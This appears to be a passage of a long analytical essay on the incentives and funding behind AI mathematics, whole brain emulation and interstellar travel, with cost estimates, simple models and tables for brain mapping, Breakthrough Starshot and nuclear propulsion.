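Secrecy makes it harder for mathematicians to learn from AI systems' results. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three hard competition problems, but it didn't publish the system's methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. The mathematician Jim Portegies told Scientific American that commercial interest was making such work more secretive.

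Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes the companies' case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that understanding makes mathematics valuable, but points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully absorbed. One famous classification runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one person to take in fully. He argues that people can build on a computer-verified proof now and work out later what it means. He compares AI with satellite navigation, which made the old skill of finding longitude unnecessary without anyone regretting the change.

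The comparison is imperfect, because a better instrument told sailors where they were, which is what they wanted to know, but a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true gets only part of what she wanted from a proof she can't follow. Nguyen also works for one of the competing companies, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

Other critics of the declaration have no such connection. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replied that nobody should have expected corporations to share mathematicians' goals. He thought the signatories had missed a chance to criticise their own institutions, which hire and promote people by counting papers. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) notes that mathematicians themselves chose the Millennium problems as deserving more attention and attached a $1 million prize to each.

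In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but disagrees with its claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, while others have the opposite priorities. He doesn't want to tell either group that its motives are wrong. OpenAI has given him early access to some of its models, but he says it has never paid him.

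His own research has suffered from the companies' success. His group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove interesting theorems without those insights, which removed one of the main reasons for the project. He still finds it worth studying how people prove theorems. Rosenblatt had also hoped that building a machine would explain natural intelligence, but researchers have built the machines without yet finding that explanation.

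The signatories' fears about students and the supply of new ideas are still mostly predictions. Their point about incentives is stronger, and Nelson's and Arrow's arguments about basic research help explain it. A company that solves a famous problem can keep much of the benefit, because the publicity brings customers and investors, but it can keep very little of the benefit from a clear explanation that helps every later student. Companies will therefore probably produce more proofs than explanations unless someone else pays for the explanations. Nguyen suggests that interpreting what AI produces may take a whole community of mathematicians, but universities that reward new results over exposition give mathematicians little reason to do this work.

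## Why mind uploading attracts little money, and what more would buy

Mind uploading has hardly any funding compared with AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole brain emulation, the usual proposed route to uploading. Adding everyone in related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software brings the number to about 5,000 at most.

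Incentives could explain this, since nobody can sell a half-finished upload. But the work is also extremely hard, and more money might not have achieved much.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

A team that wants to emulate a brain has to record the activity of neurons in living animals, map the connections between neurons in dead tissue, and build a computer model that uses both kinds of data.

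For the first task, researchers often alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when they are active, then film them through a microscope. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half of the 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The worm is difficult to record because it twists as it crawls, so software loses track of which neuron is which.

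Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in mice, roughly 1 percent of the brain, measuring each neuron about once per second. Recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17 trillion measurements a second, about 17 million times the rate achieved in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible, partly because the methods require surgery and genetic engineering.

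Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer most of its activity from dead tissue. A 2021 study of mouse cortex offers some hope, because it found that the size of a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, predicts how strong the signal is. Nobody has shown that this kind of inference works for a whole brain.

For the second task, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers have finished maps of about ten worms and of a few adult fruit flies, whose brains each have about 140,000 neurons. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a fly's entire nervous system, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.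 The largest detailed maps of mouse and human brains cover about one cubic millimetre each. In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

Electron microscopes show the shape of a neuron but little of its chemistry, which affects how it responds to signals. In 2023 researchers stimulated neurons in the head of the worm C. elegans and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. This helps explain why scientists still have no convincing digital worm, even though they have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986.

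The third task is to turn these data into a working model. One of the simplest models of a neuron treats it as a leaky container of electric charge:

τ × du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R × I

Here u is the neuron's voltage, u₀ is its resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the electrical resistance and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts and the threshold is −50. If R × I is 15 millivolts, the voltage settles at −55 and the neuron never fires. If R × I is 25, the voltage rises toward −45 and crosses the threshold, so the neuron fires repeatedly.

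More detailed models divide each neuron into sections and track the flow of different ions. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ calculations a second, depending on the level of detail required.

Computing power alone can't make up for missing data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. No one has mapped all the connections in a human brain, so the researchers estimated them from brain scans, which are far too coarse to show individual neurons. Stanford's Digital Brain Project, which models brain imaging data, doesn't copy a brain either, despite its name.

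### How synapses change

The biggest gap is in learning. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and an emulation would need the rules for these changes as well as the strength of each synapse at the moment of death.

Researchers have a rough rule for some synapses. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, the synapse becomes stronger, and if it fires just after, the synapse becomes weaker. A common version for the first case is

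Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δw is the change in strength, Δt is the time between the two firings, and A and τ are constants that researchers have to measure. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61 percent of the maximum change, and a gap of 60 milliseconds gives only 5 percent.

This simple rule doesn't capture the effects of rapid bursts or firing rate. Lasting changes take hours or days and involve chains of chemical reactions that are hard to observe in living tissue. Electron microscopy can't follow them because it requires dead tissue, so a connectome records a single moment.

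Zanichelli and colleagues left lasting changes in the brain out of their estimates of the computing power needed, and they acknowledge that emulations without such changes could not form new memories. That would be a serious defect for customers who want to outlive their bodies, because they might wake up as themselves but soon forget anything that happened after that.

The gap also makes the cost of the work hard to estimate. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Maximilian Schons budgets about $100 million to emulate an insect brain, including $75 million to record and map 50 animals. He gives no figure for extra experiments on how connections grow and disappear because he considers their cost too uncertain to guess, so the total could be much too low.

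### A fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which the team combined models that other researchers had published.

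The main model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, uses the fly connectome and treats each of about 140,000 neurons as a leaky container like the one above. Another model simulates the fly's vision. The virtual body has 87 joints and is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate some of the sensory neurons, and the brain model computes the response. A handful of neurons then control speed, turning, grooming and feeding, though in a real fly more than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the body.

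The team set by hand how strongly these neurons would affect movement, and moved the legs with software trained to imitate real flies. Vision has almost no influence on the simulated fly's behavior, and the model can barely learn.

Within two weeks, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington had posted a paper showing that a simulated worm connectome could also control a virtual fly's body. The group trained software to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectomes at the Janelia research campus, said even a random network might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the company had not made a full copy of a fly.

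This criticism applies mostly to the walking. Before anyone added a body, Shiu and his colleagues had used the connectome to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and had checked some of the predictions in real flies. So the wiring contains useful information about what neurons do, but the video is poor evidence of it. Eon itself says its results don't prove that a connectome is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

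### The price of a neuron

Mapping is the easiest task to price, because researchers can divide the cost of a finished map by the number of neurons in it. Schons gives these approximate prices:

| Animal | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Whole brain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1980s | 300 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $214 | $30 million |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | $100 | $10 million |
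| Mouse | 70 million | $1,000 | $70 billion |

People sometimes quote $100 per neuron for the fly too, as a round figure for small animals. Mouse neurons cost more because they are larger and have more branches. A person can check a fly neuron in 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for about $1 billion, the price would have to fall to one cent per neuron. The price fell 165-fold between the worm map of 1986 and the recent zebrafish work. At that rate, the further 10,000-fold drop to one cent would take about 70 years.

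Progress has recently been much faster than that. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and checking by hand $7–21 billion. Schons calculates that people using PATHFINDER, a tracing program Google has since released, could check tissue 84 times faster than Wellcome assumed. If the cost of checking fell in proportion, it would be $83–250 million. Brain mapping is benefiting from a spillover of machine-learning methods that technology companies developed mainly for other purposes.

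Two other methods could reduce the cost further. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that expands it by up to about 20 times in each direction, so they can use cheaper light microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which works like a barcode and makes the neuron easier to trace. These methods also reveal some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. But size would still be a problem, since a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would weigh about 19 tonnes.

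The NIH began a programme in 2023 that aims to scan about one-thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons argues that the new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere he puts the cost of the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. He thinks the first human map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

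### Budgets and dates for a working emulation

A map is only part of an emulation. Schons also estimates what a complete model would cost and when it might arrive:

| Brain | Budget | Date | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | About $100 million | 3 to 8 years | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

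Within his error bars, the human emulation could arrive as late as the 2090s and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He calls the central estimates optimistic, and they depend on researchers first succeeding with a smaller brain. In his earlier guide, he allowed up to 20 extra years for the mouse.

These figures are informed guesses, which Schons based on cost trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers. He wants the field to grow, and his co-author Shiu owns shares in Eon. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, but the estimates are untested because nobody has yet uploaded even an insect.

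Schons also expects researchers to build the first human emulation by combining data from many brains, which would probably produce a generic model without any one person's memories or personality. Uploading a specific person would require a further advance, for which he gives no price or date.

### Who pays now

Most of the relevant work takes place in ordinary neuroscience laboratories. Governments fund most of that work, according to a survey of laboratory heads in *Which sources fund your neuroscience research?* (López Lloreda, 2025), which also reports that researchers are relying more on philanthropy as the US government cancels grants. Medical agencies hope for better treatments, while other funders want to understand the brain. Both get useful results long before anyone completes an emulation.

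*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, about 1 percent of the NIH's annual budget. Schons gives about $8 billion for the past ten years, or $0.8 billion a year. Both figures can be right only if spending quadrupled, from about $2 billion in the first decade to $8 billion in the second. The totals also depend heavily on which research counts as basic.

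Neither figure measures spending on emulation, which is much lower. Employing 500 people at $150,000 a year each, the amount Schons budgets for staff, would cost $75 million a year. Equipment would add to this, but probably fewer than 500 people work on emulation. Anthropic took in more than $75 million in half a day in the third quarter of 2026.

Some of the most useful data came from a project meant to improve AI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started MICrONS in the hope that the brain's wiring would suggest new machine-learning methods. It spent about $100 million and produced the wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with recordings of activity from the same tissue. Neuroscientists gained a great deal from the project, but AI developers have so far made their largest advances without it.

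Philanthropists pay for some work aimed directly at emulation. The Fieldcrest Foundation and the Foresight Institute supported the 2025 report. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, describes $25,000 awards for research on reading memories from preserved brains, and a $100,000 grand prize for the first true demonstration. Uploading a particular person would depend on this ability, yet the grand prize is less than one scientist costs per year in Schons's budgets.

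### Why buyers are waiting

Early AI products helped pay for better ones, but emulation has no obvious equivalent. Schons suggests that models of small brains might help drug companies choose experiments, or help engineers learn how a fly does so much with so little energy. He thinks models of honeybees and mosquitoes could be the first to have real economic value, because those insects affect crops and disease. But nobody has shown that customers would pay for any of this, and he says the field still needs to make a clear case to funders.

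A company would also find it hard to keep the benefits to itself. Scientists usually publish connectomes for anyone to use, so a rival could build on an expensive map for free. Nelson and Arrow described this problem for basic research.

Even a finished human emulation might be unprofitable at first. Schons estimates that running one would take about 20,000 graphics chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, the chips would cost $40,000 an hour, and the emulation might think no faster than a person. An employer who wants a digital worker can already buy AI for far less. The customers most likely to pay that much are wealthy people who want to survive their deaths, but a generic emulation would be no use to them.

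They would also have to wait a long time. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a firm certain to receive $100 billion in 2048 should spend no more than about $23 billion on it today. If the payment arrived in 2098, the limit would be less than $800 million. Schons's range of dates includes both years, and a real firm couldn't be certain of success.

The incentive view would therefore predict the lack of commercial funding. It is less clear why philanthropists and governments haven't paid for the insect project. It would cost about as much as MICrONS, $100 million, and would answer questions that now make every larger estimate so uncertain. Some people who care about long-term benefits may never have considered it, or may doubt that emulation is possible. Others hope that emulations could make AI safer, which was the reason for Schons's interest, though he is now less sure.

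### The Human Brain Project

Europe has already tried spending a lot on brain simulation. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland to simulate a rodent's brain, and in 2009 he said a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which took up related goals. The EU planned to spend about €1 billion over a decade, but the project had received only about €600 million when it ended in 2023.

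The project did not simulate a human brain in realistic detail. One of Blue Brain's larger models had 4.2 million neurons, about 2 percent of a rat's brain. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals proved harder than expected. The Human Brain Project also produced detailed brain atlases, shared computing services and chips that imitate some features of neurons.

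Poor management was partly responsible. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising the project's management and narrow aims, and many threatened to boycott it. After a review, the project's leaders focused more on shared tools, so much of the €600 million paid for something other than the simulation that had made the project famous.

But better managers would still have lacked the data. In 2013 the worm was the only animal with a complete connectome, so anyone modelling a rat had to guess most of the connections. The American war on cancer had run into a similar shortage of knowledge.

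The project is good evidence that money for simulation can't replace missing data, but much weaker evidence of what the same money would have achieved if spent on recording and mapping brains. MICrONS cost about a sixth as much and delivered the kind of data it had promised. The fly map needed about 33 person-years of checking, and other researchers were soon using it to build models. These results suggest that more money would quickly buy better maps. They give less reason to expect quick progress on how synapses change, because scientists still don't know how to measure this across a whole brain.

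### Sandberg's model of 2014

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to calculate how money and scientific progress would together determine the date of the first human emulation. To account for uncertainty, he drew each unknown number at random and repeated the calculation many times.

For each scenario, his program first chose how detailed the emulation had to be, which determined the computing power required, C. It then chose a budget for computers, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. Another part of the program projected how much computing power a dollar would buy in each future year, M(t), from past trends that eventually level off. The hardware was ready in the first year when

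M(t) × B ≥ C

Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would start at some point in the next 30 years and typically take about a decade. He gave neuroscience a much wider range, because he saw no good way to predict how long it would take to turn a scan into a working model. The emulation arrived when the last of the three was ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Suppose the hardware is ready in 2050, scanning in 2035 and neuroscience in 2061. The emulation then arrives in 2061, and a bigger budget for computers would not make it arrive sooner. If neuroscience were ready in 2040 instead, the emulation would have to wait for the hardware, and more money for computers would help. But if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a budget ten times larger saves only about six and a half years. Moving from the model's smallest budget to its largest saves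 about 20 years.

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In those where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040. In about a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

When Sandberg used older data on computing costs, the median moved only to 2059, but computers never became powerful enough in 51 percent of scenarios, and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck. He warned that the output was largely a combination of his own guesses, and that readers should take it "with a great deal of salt".

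These dates now mainly show what an informed researcher thought in 2014. Sandberg left the cost of scanning out of the budget, although Schons expects the first human map to cost about 100 times the largest sum in the model. Computers have also improved faster than the data. Zanichelli and colleagues think that if anyone had the measurements to build a moderately detailed human emulation, the largest AI computing clusters could run it, though delays in moving data between chips might be a problem.

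## Why interstellar travel has no steady funder

Nobody knows how detailed a working brain emulation would have to be, so estimates of its cost are mostly guesses. With a starship, physicists can at least calculate the minimum energy, because it depends only on mass and speed. The kinetic energy of a craft of mass m is

E = (γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the craft's speed and c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second. At a fifth of the speed of light, γ is 1.0206, so each kilogram has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy. The table compares this with the output of the Three Gorges Dam in China, the world's largest power station, with a capacity of 22.5 gigawatts.

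| Craft at a fifth of light speed | Energy in joules | Time for Three Gorges to generate it | Cost at $100 per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-gram probe | 1.9 × 10¹² | 82 seconds | $50,000 |
| One kilogram | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 23 hours | $50 million |
| 100-tonne crewed ship | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 260 years | $5 trillion |

The world's total energy supply passed 600 × 10¹⁸ joules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The crewed ship would need nearly a third of that to reach its speed, and about as much again to stop, even if its engines wasted nothing. And 100 tonnes is very little for a ship that people would live in for more than 20 years, given that the International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes.

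A slower ship would be much cheaper. At 2 percent of light speed, it would need only a hundredth of the energy, but the trip would take over 200 years. Using machines instead of a human crew would also save weight.

### Apollo, Orion and NERVA

Fear of a rival led to the largest sums any government has spent on spaceflight. The United States founded NASA in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Space Insider's *NASA's Budget Over Time* puts the agency's inflation-adjusted budget at about $5 billion in 1958 and over $67 billion in 1964 and 1965. In a taped 1962 meeting, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that beating the Soviets to the Moon was what justified the expense.

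NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9 percent in 1961 to a peak of roughly 4.4 percent in 1966 and is now 0.36 percent, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA's Budget Is Huge (When It's Really Tiny)*. By the first Moon landing in 1969, NASA's budget had dropped to about $41 billion, partly because contractors had finished developing the rockets. But no project of similar size replaced Apollo. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) puts the cost of Apollo up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. He expects Artemis, the current American Moon programme, to spend about $105 billion by the same point.

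Project Orion, which began in 1958, might have led to faster spacecraft. Physicists including Freeman Dyson planned to explode nuclear bombs behind a ship and let the blasts push against a thick plate. Dyson later calculated that a giant version could reach about 3 percent of the speed of light and pass Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in about 130 years. The Pentagon spent a little over $10 million on Orion, but the air force couldn't find a military use that justified building the ship, and NASA preferred ordinary rockets for the Moon. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and Orion's funding ended in 1965.

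The other project was NERVA, a rocket engine in which a nuclear reactor heats hydrogen and blows it out of a nozzle. Engineers tested a series of reactors in the Nevada desert, and one ran at about 4,100 megawatts for 12 minutes. The government cancelled the programme in 1973. Orrerie's *Nuclear Thermal and Electric Propulsion* attributes the cancellation to the budget and the falling priority of a trip to Mars, not to technical failure.

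More money for NERVA could have made a trip to Mars quicker, but the engine could never have reached another star in a reasonable time. A rocket's final speed is

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. NERVA's exhaust left at about 8 kilometres a second, roughly twice the speed that chemical fuel allows. To reach 24 kilometres a second, a NERVA ship would have to start with 20 times its empty mass. To reach 1 percent of the speed of light, it would have to start with about 10¹⁶³ times its empty mass, which is far more than the observable universe contains. Starship designers therefore turned to bombs, fusion and beams of light. Williams (2026), in *Interstellar Travel IV*, notes that the nuclear and fusion proposals paralleled Cold War work on rockets and nuclear weapons.

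### Nuclear propulsion up to 2026

The United States has spent nearly $20 billion, adjusted for inflation, on nuclear power and propulsion in space, according to a study described in The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power*. It has put one reactor into orbit, in 1965. The Soviet Union launched dozens, often to power spy satellites (*MIT Technology Review Reports NASA Plans Nuclear-Powered Mars Spacecraft by 2028*, 2026). The Soviet military had a continuing use for them, which probably explains much of the difference.

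In 2023 NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began developing a new nuclear rocket called DRACO, which they hoped to fly by 2027. DARPA pulled out in 2025. Its deputy director, Rob McHenry, said that SpaceX had made launches so much cheaper that the fuel savings no longer seemed worth the development cost. He added that the programme had probably underestimated the risks of launching a reactor, and that DARPA didn't want to pay to upgrade the government facilities needed for ground tests.

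Bhavya Lal, a former NASA official and co-author of the study, said of DRACO that "nobody was asking for it". In her view, the United States had the physics, the money and the people, and mainly lacked missions that needed a reactor. This demand-pull explanation fits the Soviet case. But Lal was arguing for a new programme, and DRACO's testing problems suggest that engineering mattered too.

NASA's plans for nuclear propulsion reversed within a year. In May 2025 it proposed to spend nothing on it. In the spring of 2026 it announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a 12-tonne craft that will use a reactor to make electricity for its thrusters and carry three small helicopters to Mars. NASA's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* gives late 2028 as the launch target. In November NASA completed a major review and settled key parts of the design (NASA, 2026).

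Rivalry partly explains the renewed interest. China and Russia have proposed a reactor for a base at the Moon's south pole, and Lal warned that China could use one to keep other countries out of the surrounding area. NASA describes its Mars flight as a step towards an American reactor on the Moon. The craft's reactor will supply 20 kilowatts, and at that rate it would take 35 million years to produce enough energy to bring the craft to a fifth of light speed.

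### Breakthrough Starshot

In 2009 Philip Lubin, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, went to a conference on directed energy (focused lasers, microwaves or particle beams) at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. The people there mostly wanted to shoot down missiles. Lubin began to wonder whether a much larger laser could deflect an asteroid, and later whether it could push a spacecraft to another star. NASA funded his research on both ideas.

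Lubin's plan eventually reached Yuri Milner, a billionaire technology investor, who told him that he had dreamed of going to the stars since childhood. In April 2016 Milner and the physicist Stephen Hawking announced Breakthrough Starshot, with a pledge of $100 million towards a proof of concept. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* calls this more than anyone had ever dedicated to interstellar travel.

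The design avoids the problem of fuel by leaving the engine on Earth. A mother ship would release sails four or five metres across, each weighing about a gram and carrying a tiny computer with instruments. On the ground, 100 million small lasers would combine their light into a single 100-gigawatt beam and shine it on one sail for about ten minutes. Light carries momentum, so it pushes a perfect mirror with a force of

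F = 2P / c

where P is the power of the beam. For 100 gigawatts this is only about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. But on a craft of a few grams it produces an acceleration tens of thousands of times that of gravity on Earth. The probe would reach a fifth of the speed of light and pass Alpha Centauri about 20 years later, without stopping.

Sending the results home is also difficult. Mason Peck, a Cornell University engineer who worked on the project, recalled that Milner wanted video or high-resolution images. Peck thought a single yes-or-no answer would be valuable, such as whether a planet's air has a certain amount of oxygen. The project's later goal was to send back 100 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph.

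Researchers have combined the beams of tens of lasers in a laboratory and identified silicon nitride as a promising sail material, but the sail-like structures they have made from it are only a few millimetres across. They also have to correct the beam for air turbulence, which would require millions of adjustments a second.

The project paid out far less than Milner had pledged. Lubin calculates that it spent about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts. His own group received less than $200,000 from it over eight years, under 5 percent of the group's funding for interstellar work. NASA contributed much more. Pete Worden, the project's director, told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had put it on hold and were trying to pass parts of it to others.

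James Benford, a physicist who led the project's sail team, replied in 2026 that Starshot had neither failed nor ended. He said that the first phase was only meant to look for fatal flaws and find credible solutions, that it had done so, and that the organisers paused in 2024 to restructure and seek wider support. He called the figure of $4.5 million absurd and estimated that Milner had spent $25 million, which is still only a quarter of his pledge. Part of the gap may arise because Lubin counted only contracts, while Benford also had meetings, advisers and staff in mind. The organisers haven't published accounts or their final report, so outsiders can't check either figure.

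Benford may well be right that the first phase met its aims, but those aims were modest. He places the results at level 2 on the nine-level engineering scale of technological maturity, meaning that the solutions exist on paper and still need experiments. He puts the cost of the whole research programme, including the first phase, at $120 million. He also admits that the people who did the work have moved to other projects during the pause, and that any successors will have to relearn much of what they knew. A single donor can start a field quickly, but the work then depends on his continued interest.

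### The price of the laser

Building the laser would cost far more than the research. Kelvin Long, a physicist who worked on Starshot, told Scientific American that laser power costs about $100 per watt and has to fall to between 1 and 5 cents. For a 100-gigawatt laser, the bill would be:

| Price per watt | Cost of the laser |
|---|---|
| $100 | $10 trillion |
| $1 | $100 billion |
| $0.10 | $10 billion |
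| $0.01 | $1 billion |

At the current price, the laser would cost about 400 times NASA's annual budget. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, Benford (2026) aims for a total cost of about $10 billion and thinks prices need to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Long's figures imply a factor of at least 2,000. The project would also have to pay for energy storage, since an ordinary electricity grid can't supply 100 gigawatts on demand.

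The sponsor would have to spend a huge sum before the first launch, but launching each probe would be cheap by comparison. Ten minutes at 100 gigawatts uses about 17,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $1.7 million at $100 per megawatt-hour, though losses in the lasers would add to that.

The price of solar panels has fallen this far, from about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to about 30 cents in the early 2020s. If laser prices followed the same path over the next 50 years, Starshot's laser would cost about $30 billion. But solar panels had paying customers throughout, first for satellites and remote equipment and later for homes and power stations. Laser prices would fall as far only if people spent decades buying lasers for other purposes.

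### The wait calculation

A sponsor who could afford a starship might still prefer to wait for a faster one. Kennedy (2006) called this an incentive trap in *Interstellar Travel*. If speeds keep improving, travellers who leave early can expect a later ship to overtake them, so each generation has a reason to leave the launch to the next.

Suppose a trip would take 100 years with today's best ship, and speeds double every 15 years. If the ship leaves after t years, the total time until it arrives is

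T = t + 100 / 2^(t/15)

| Years of waiting | Years of travel | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 50 | 65 |
| 33 | 22 | 55 |
| 45 | 12.5 | 57.5 |

*Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) extends Kennedy's calculation to speeds near that of light. In Heller's example, a ship that left today would arrive 35 years after one that left 15 years from now. But waiting stops helping after about 33 years, because each year of delay shortens the trip by around 4.6 percent, which is less than a year once the trip is shorter than about 22 years.

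The best time to leave depends heavily on how fast travel speeds grow. Kennedy assumed growth of 1.4 percent a year for a six-light-year trip to Barnard's Star. The best plan was to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Heller assumed 4.7 percent a year, which he got by comparing the speeds of an 1804 steam locomotive and Voyager 1, the space probe leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second.

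Heller's own example is a reason to doubt that speeds will keep rising by themselves. He dates Voyager's speed to 2015, but the probe left Earth in 1977, and nothing launched since is leaving the solar system faster. If departure speeds had doubled every 15 years, a probe launched in 2026 would leave at about 160 kilometres a second. Speeds rose for two centuries because people wanted faster trains, planes and missiles. Hardly anyone has had a practical reason to leave the solar system faster, so engineers have done little work on it. If every sponsor waits for others to improve the engines, the improvements that justify waiting may never come.

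The wait calculation also doesn't justify Starshot's pause. A 20-year flight is already below Heller's threshold, so if the laser existed, there would be no point in waiting for a better one. Kennedy argued that holding off in the hope of a breakthrough is irrational because overall growth is the sum of progress in many fields, so a single discovery is unlikely to change it suddenly.

Some sponsors may also not care about arriving first. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (Millis, 2011) points out that someone who wants to leave Earth as soon as possible, or to stimulate new technology, has good reason to launch early.

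### Launch dates from energy trends

Marc Millis, of the Tau Zero Foundation, which promotes research on interstellar flight, also tried to estimate when the first missions could leave. He asked when the world would produce enough energy to spare some for a starship. World energy production grew by an average of 1.89 percent a year between 1980 and 2007. To estimate what share a society would devote to such a mission, Millis took the energy used to launch the Space Shuttle in its busiest year relative to American energy use, which was about 1.3 parts in a million. He then calculated the launch year as

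year = 2007 + ln(P / P₂₀₀₇) / ln(1 + g)

where P₂₀₀₇ is the world's power production in 2007, P is the production at which that tiny share would cover the mission, and g is the yearly growth rate.

| Mission, with perfectly efficient propulsion | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ship for 500 people, 25,000 tonnes | About 2200 | 2106 to 4220 |
| Ten-tonne probe that stops at Alpha Centauri within 75 years | About 2500 | 2247 to 7343 |

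The ship for 500 people comes first because it would travel only just fast enough to escape the Sun's gravity. It has no destination, so it would be a refuge in space rather than a mission to another star. With a rocket instead of perfect propulsion, Millis's central dates become roughly 2500 for the ship and 2600 for the probe.

The ranges cover only the uncertainty in energy growth. Growth since 2007 seems to have been slower, at about 1 percent a year, though Millis and the Energy Institute count energy slightly differently. At 1 percent, the colony ship would have to wait until about 2360.

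Millis pointed out that Dyson in 1968 and Brice Cassenti in 1982, using different methods, had also estimated that the first missions were two centuries away. But two centuries from 1968 is 2168, while two centuries from Millis's study is after 2200, so the predicted date has moved later.

If people devoted ten times as large a share of their energy to the mission as Millis assumed, both dates would be about 120 years earlier. His forecast therefore partly assumes the answer to the funding question, because it treats Shuttle-era priorities as permanent.

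It also applies only to heavy craft. A Starshot launch would use about five times the energy that Millis gives for one Shuttle launch, and the United States launched nine Shuttles in 1985 alone. By his method, the world already has enough energy for a gram-sized probe, and the obstacle is the price of the laser.

### Who else might pay for the parts

AI researchers got cheap chips because gamers' purchases had funded the chips' development. Buyers with other goals might similarly fund technology that interstellar travel needs, but each group would cover only part of the work.

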